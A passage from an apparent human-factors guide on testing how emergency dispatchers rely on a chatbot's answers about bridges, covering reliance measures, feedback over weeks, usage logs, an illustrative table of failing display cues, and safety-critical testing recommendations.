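However, asking people for a judgement before they see the advice may make a display look safer in a test than it will be at work, where dispatchers read the chatbot's answer first. HFES notes that people tend to anchor on an AI's recommendation and then look for information for or against it. Recording their own judgement first makes it easier for them to notice when they disagree with the AI. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a judgement both before and after the advice.

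The alternative is to show the answer immediately and estimate reliance from the group without the chatbot, a method used in *Beyond AI advice* (2026). If 40% of that group disagrees with the chatbot about a bridge, but only 10% of those who saw its answer do, then the answer changed the minds of about

$$\frac{40-10}{40}=75\%$$

of the people it could have changed. *Beyond AI advice* sets this figure to zero when everyone in the control group already agrees with the AI. It seems better to leave those cases out, because nobody had a mind to change. The method works for groups but can't show which individuals relied on the answer. A tester with enough participants could use both methods, and trust the second more if the results differ.

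### Feedback and use over weeks

If the tester tells dispatchers after each answer whether they were right, they can learn within an hour which cues to trust. At work they may never find out whether they were right, so the main test should give them only the feedback they would get on the job. Testing a separate group with full feedback would show whether training could help.

One session also can't show how dispatchers will use the display once it is no longer new. After three weeks of right answers, they may stop looking at the dates, and after one serious error they may stop using the chatbot. The tester can repeat the test after several weeks with new answers and compare d-prime and the criterion with their values in the first session. She should plant wrong answers only in training exercises, since a dispatcher on duty could act on one.

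The chatbot may also change. In their framework, Boring and colleagues call for testing with users when an organization introduces a system, and for periodic audits of how people work with it afterwards. They report that people can have trouble using and trusting a model that does well on automated tests. The next audit is therefore still needed even if a software update passes the developer's accuracy tests.

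Logs from real use are cheaper to collect than repeated tests but provide less information. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers and the user's next message after each. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, they asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. The study counts the other replies as acceptance, but some of those users may have looked the claim up elsewhere or ignored it. The logs don't record clicks on sources or whether an answer was right, so nobody can calculate d-prime from them.

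Logs can show whether a display supplies the cues at all. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers they examined mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address.

### How failures show in the data

The four displays in the made-up results below fail in different ways. D-prime is about 0.8 throughout, and 80 of every 100 answers are right.

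| Result | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Handled correctly | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue (control) | 85% | 59% | 76 | 20 s |
| Users don't notice the cue | 85% | 59% | 76 | 20 s |
| Users read it as a quality seal | 95% | 80% | 80 | 17 s |
| It slows users without a gain | 85% | 59% | 76 | 30 s |
| It makes users distrust everything | 60% | 29% | 62 | 25 s |

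If participants don't notice a cue, every result will match the control. The developer can confirm that this is the cause by asking participants afterwards what date an answer had, or by tracking their eyes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists noticing the relevant cues among the first conditions for successful monitoring. The developer should make an unnoticed cue more prominent before concluding that it doesn't work.

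Of the displays that fail, the quality seal is the easiest to mistake for a success. With it, users accept more answers, work faster and handle four more correctly, and they would probably report more trust. But they also accept many more wrong answers, and would accept most wrong answers that had a good-looking but irrelevant source. If the chatbot later became less accurate, the seal would not help them notice.

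If a display slows users without improving their judgement, they are evidently noticing it but may not know what to do with the information. Interviews can help to show whether this is the problem. If dispatchers say that they read every date but didn't know how old was too old, the label should perhaps say "older than the last bridge inspection".

A tester who counts only the errors that people catch can mistake general distrust for better judgement. The users in the last row reject 71% of wrong answers, up from 41%, but they also reject 40% of right ones. Chen and colleagues found an extreme case among their language-model checkers. The most susceptible model's rate of rejecting correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% when the recommendations came with a longer account of how another system had supposedly verified them. People may react differently, but a tester can check whether they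 also reject more correct answers.

Averages can also hide two opposite failures. If half the dispatchers take the cue as a guarantee and the other half distrust everything, total acceptance may barely change. Plotting each person's two acceptance rates will show both groups.

### Testing for safety-critical use

For safety-critical uses, HFES recommends testing under realistic conditions with representative users. Developers must show that operators can detect when the AI is performing badly and safely take control in time to avoid an accident. The test must account for operators being less alert or distracted by other tasks.

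HFES also says that developers should have to show that the system is at least as safe as manual operation, both when the AI is reliable and when it isn't. Comparing displays A and B can't show this, because both groups use the chatbot. The tester would need a third group of dispatchers who work from the council's own list of bridges instead, and would have to report results separately for cases where the chatbot is wrong. In *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a slide on high-consequence systems, HFES also tells developers to test the person and the AI together.

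For the dispatchers, a realistic test might come late in a night shift, with phones ringing and one wrong answer after 200 right ones. If the engine will reach the bridge in six minutes, and a dispatcher takes two minutes to become suspicious, two to check the council's notice and one to radio the crew, she has a minute to spare. The tester needs to look at the slow cases as well as the average, because if one dispatcher in ten takes seven minutes, the engine will already be on the bridge in one case in ten.
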